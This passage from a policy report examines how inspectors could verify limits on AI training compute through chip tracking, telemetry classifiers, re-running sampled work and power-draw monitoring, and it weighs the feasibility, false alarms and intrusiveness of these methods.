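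Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has located hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellite images can reveal large sites. In a test by Joshua Clymer that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This is thin evidence for a precise cut-off, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites are harder to detect because they use ordinary cooling equipment and employ fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go unnoticed.

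At an MFU of 40%, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in almost ten months. Enforcing a low limit therefore depends heavily on finding small sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests exempting data centres that are too small or have the wrong type of chip for a large run. The exemption would spare many operators from inspections but, like the American cluster trigger, it would miss a run spread over several small sites. Progress in distributed training could make such runs practical.

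### Usage logs

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can look at its records. Erben and colleagues describe Yonadav Shavit's proposal that chips log their own activity and regulators regularly inspect the logs, but note that the necessary technology isn't available yet.

Existing chips report simpler data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then trained a classifier to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of training runs and mistaking 3.06% of other runs for training.

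They also tested it on families of disguised workloads that were new to it, and accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. Training on several chips at once was easier to recognise, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%, but the tests used no more than eight chips.

Collecting these readings takes almost no resources and doesn't slow the chip, whereas one method that monitors chips in more detail increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. The readings contain no model parameters, training data or user text, so they raise fewer confidentiality problems than most other checks.

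A false-positive rate of 3% would still be a problem across a large fleet. Suppose 10,000 of 1 million chips are secretly training and inspectors classify each chip once. They would flag about 9,900 of the training chips and about 30,000 of the others, so three out of four flags would be wrong. Inspectors could reduce the number of wrong flags by looking for large groups of flagged chips on the same network, although a type of inference mistaken for training could also cause a whole group to be flagged.

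The readings are useful only if the operator cannot falsify them, but the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings from tampering. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores what inspectors can learn without trusting the chip or its host computer. Changes in how long calculations and memory operations take can provide statistical evidence of patterns of use, but not a log of what ran.

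### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the work. For a training run, the developer would supply the code, the data and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would pick segments of the run at random, rerun each one on trusted computers from the checkpoint before it, and compare the results.

A small sample can be enough. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

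1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 re-runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A 90-day run contains 129,600 one-minute segments, so re-running 300 would take about 0.2% of the run's compute, plus the compute needed to get from a checkpoint to the start of each segment.

Inference is harder to repeat exactly because a chip may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to control this variation. Inspectors would also need users' prompts, which are often private. To re-run training, they would need the developer's models, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. The proposed safeguard is to re-run the work on a small cluster that both sides have vetted and physically secured.

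Detecting code and data designed to make a false declaration pass the check is still an open research problem. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore combines re-running with external sensors, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work adds up to the total.

### Watching the network and the power supply

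A network tap intercepts the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. It could be very informative because chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates. But nobody has yet worked out how to verify a workload from this traffic, and the strongest versions of the tap would require new hardware next to the chips. The tap would also have access to sensitive data, so both sides would have to vet it and the analysis would have to remain confidential.

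Power sensors reveal much less about a developer's secrets. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The methods they tested for disguising workloads reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

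A classifier like this has to learn what training looks like, including the disguises its designers can think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything that looked different. This lets inspectors check time that an operator has declared as idle or as inference. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

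The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But when they included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training. An alarm shows only that a chip did undeclared work, which could be harmless.

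Clamping a probe to every chip would require physical access and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably continuous monitoring on site. One meter for a whole facility would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the regular rhythm of training steps. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

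| Method | Tested on | Undisguised training detected | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine chip types | 98.9% of runs | 43–87% accuracy | 3.06% of other runs |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 94–100% of recordings | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 3% of recordings in the wrong class |
| Current probe, permitted work only (Kimpson) | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | At least 99.9% | One in 8.8 hours |
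| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 27% of windows, 87% of day-long runs | 1% of windows, 0.1% of day-long runs |

The tests used different workloads and disguises, so the rows aren't a ranking. Kimpson's high detection rates, for example, are for disguises that weren't designed to defeat his monitor. One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would also mean more than 100,000 an hour on a million chips, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

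The facility meter would produce about three false alarms a day if inspectors reacted to every five-minute window. Combining the windows over a day lowers the rate to one false alarm in 1,000 days and also catches most disguised runs. In small training experiments, the most effective disguises took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

The simulation is still far from matching a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular rhythm can trigger the detector, and the batteries and dummy calculations that protect the grid may remove the rhythm it is meant to detect.

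### How much work a power reading can miss

A machine may have done undeclared work even if a meter detects no training rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a power reading would fail to rule out. It expresses this amount, β, as a share of the work the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format.

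The energy per operation varies. On an A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers the chip multiplied. Because inspectors can't tell from the meter whether the declared work was cheap or expensive, they have to allow for the higher figure, and the difference could pay for undeclared operations. Those operations must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. With the measured values, the limit is roughly:

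β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the declared work as a share of peak capacity. The first amount grows with h because more declared work can hide more undeclared work. The second shrinks as h grows because there is less time left. The factor of 2 allows for undeclared work at 8 bits.

In the worst case, h is 0.42 and β is 1.16, so the meter could not rule out more undeclared work than the machine could do at 16 bits in the entire period. For a service that uses 21% of its 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's did, β is 0.71. At 90%, it is 0.20. These upper limits assume the worst value of every input, so the real maximum may be lower. In a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed to test the limit, at least 0.41 could be hidden.

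If inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose the other restrictions the paper considers, β falls to 0.059. If that result also held for H100s, 5.9% of the peak capacity of 1 million chips would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, almost as much as in the calculation for spare inference chips. Power readings can therefore considerably narrow down what the chips could have been doing, but they aren't enough on their own to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on a fleet this large.

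### Showing that spare chips could not train

Undeclared work needs free machine time, so an operator could instead show that its spare chips were unavailable for training, most simply by switching them off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to power off chips whose work inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would continuously check that the chips stayed off.

This works well for chips that an operator won't need for weeks, but not for a reserve that has to respond within seconds. If operators had to switch chips off at night, they also couldn't use them for research during those hours, as DeepSeek does. At $2 per chip-hour, 180,000 unused chips cost about $8.6 million a day.

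Some proposals would limit the speed of connections between chips. Small groups of chips could still serve users, but they couldn't easily be used together for a large training run. The limit would be less effective against rollouts, which need less communication between chips.

An operator could also fill the spare time with permitted, low-priority work and let inspectors re-run samples of it. But if a job could reach an MFU of 40% and the operator declares 30%, the job could have finished in three quarters of the declared time, leaving a quarter unexplained. To detect this, inspectors would need to know the best utilisation each job could have achieved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating that utilisation, and the power signature that goes with it, among the problems researchers still have to solve.

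### Feasibility and intrusion

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that governments could verify such an agreement soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is optimistic about the long term, but predicts that operators will probably be able to evade chip-based and sensor-based checks until research has advanced substantially. Governments could start protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff sooner, but it isn't clear how well this would work in a state that punishes disclosure.

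Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored sites, because inspectors could cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort. A shutdown would stop a violation, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it could also cut off valuable or critical services. Inspectors would need strong evidence before shutting a site down. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

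Intrusion is also a serious objection. Complete records would show when a developer trains its models, how much demand it has and how much capacity it holds in reserve. Google does not disclose even an average figure for how busy its chips are, and governments would be more protective of military work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes limiting inspections to uses of thousands of chips over several months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards would protect small companies and researchers, but the limit on inspections would also exempt small sites that could take part in distributed training.

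As algorithms improve, it could become possible to build dangerous models at sites that are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

All this makes a high limit much easier to verify than a low one. In a fleet of 1 million H100s, inspectors could leave several percent of the chip time unexplained and still rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require monthly accounts accurate to about a thousandth of the chip time and a way to find hidden sites with 1,000 chips, which could reach the limit in 29 days. None of the published tests comes close to that. But a limit of 10^27 FLOP would permit models far larger than Llama 3.1 405B, and if those are already dangerous, verifying the limit would not make the agreement effective.
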